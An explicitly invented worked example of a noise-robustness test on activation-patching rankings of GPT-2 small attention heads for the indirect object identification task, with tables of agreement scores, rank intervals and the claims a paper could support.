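The following report describes an invented noise test on the heads of GPT-2 small:

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Prompts | 400 IOI pairs from 15 templates. In the corrupted prompt, a third name replaces the second "John". |
| Scores | Exact patching in the clean run, logit difference, signed ranking. |
| Noise | Gaussian noise on all token embeddings, with σ = 0.05 embedding standard deviations, one draw per pair and the same draw on both prompts. |
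| Behaviour check | Noise lowers the logit difference from 3.0 to 2.9. The limit was 10%, and no pairs were dropped. |
| Agreement with noise | The top tens share nine heads, a Jaccard index of 0.82 (one swap, chance level 0.04). The index is 1 for the top nine and the top eleven. Within the original top ten, τ_b is 0.91. |
| Margin at the cutoff | 0.01, between heads J and K. |
| Other noise levels | The top seven heads stay the same up to σ = 0.2. The model fails the behaviour check at σ = 0.4. |
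| Agreement between samples | The mean Jaccard index over 100 bootstrap sets is 0.82. For two halves of the prompts, it is 0.77 without noise. Noise alone gives 0.86 on the same halves. |
| Rank intervals (95%, all heads at once) | A: 1. B: 2. C, D and E: 3–5. J and K: 8–13. |
| Diagnosis for J and K | They swap because they are nearly tied. Six heads compete for the last three places. |
| Diagnosis for E | Noise raises its score from 0.41 to 0.52 and its rank from fifth to third. Its restoration score stays at 0.80. Patching E together with head Q gives 0.95 without noise and 0.94 with it, so Q is probably a partial substitute. |
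| Templates | A ranks first in all 15. |

In this example, the choice of prompts affects the top ten more than the noise does. The bootstrap index passes the 0.8 threshold, but the rank intervals show that the data can't determine which heads hold the last three places.

A paper with these results could claim: "On IOI prompts from these 15 templates, head A has the largest component score in GPT-2 small, and it stays first under slight embedding noise. With 95% confidence, the ten heads with the largest scores on the original prompts are among the 13 we list. We can't determine the order of C, D and E, and E's score depends on head Q."

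The paper could not claim that the 13 heads are the mechanism. Suppose they restore 88% of the logit difference on new prompts, and the same set with head Q in place of head E restores 87%. The paper should then report both sets, because the evidence gives no good reason to prefer one.
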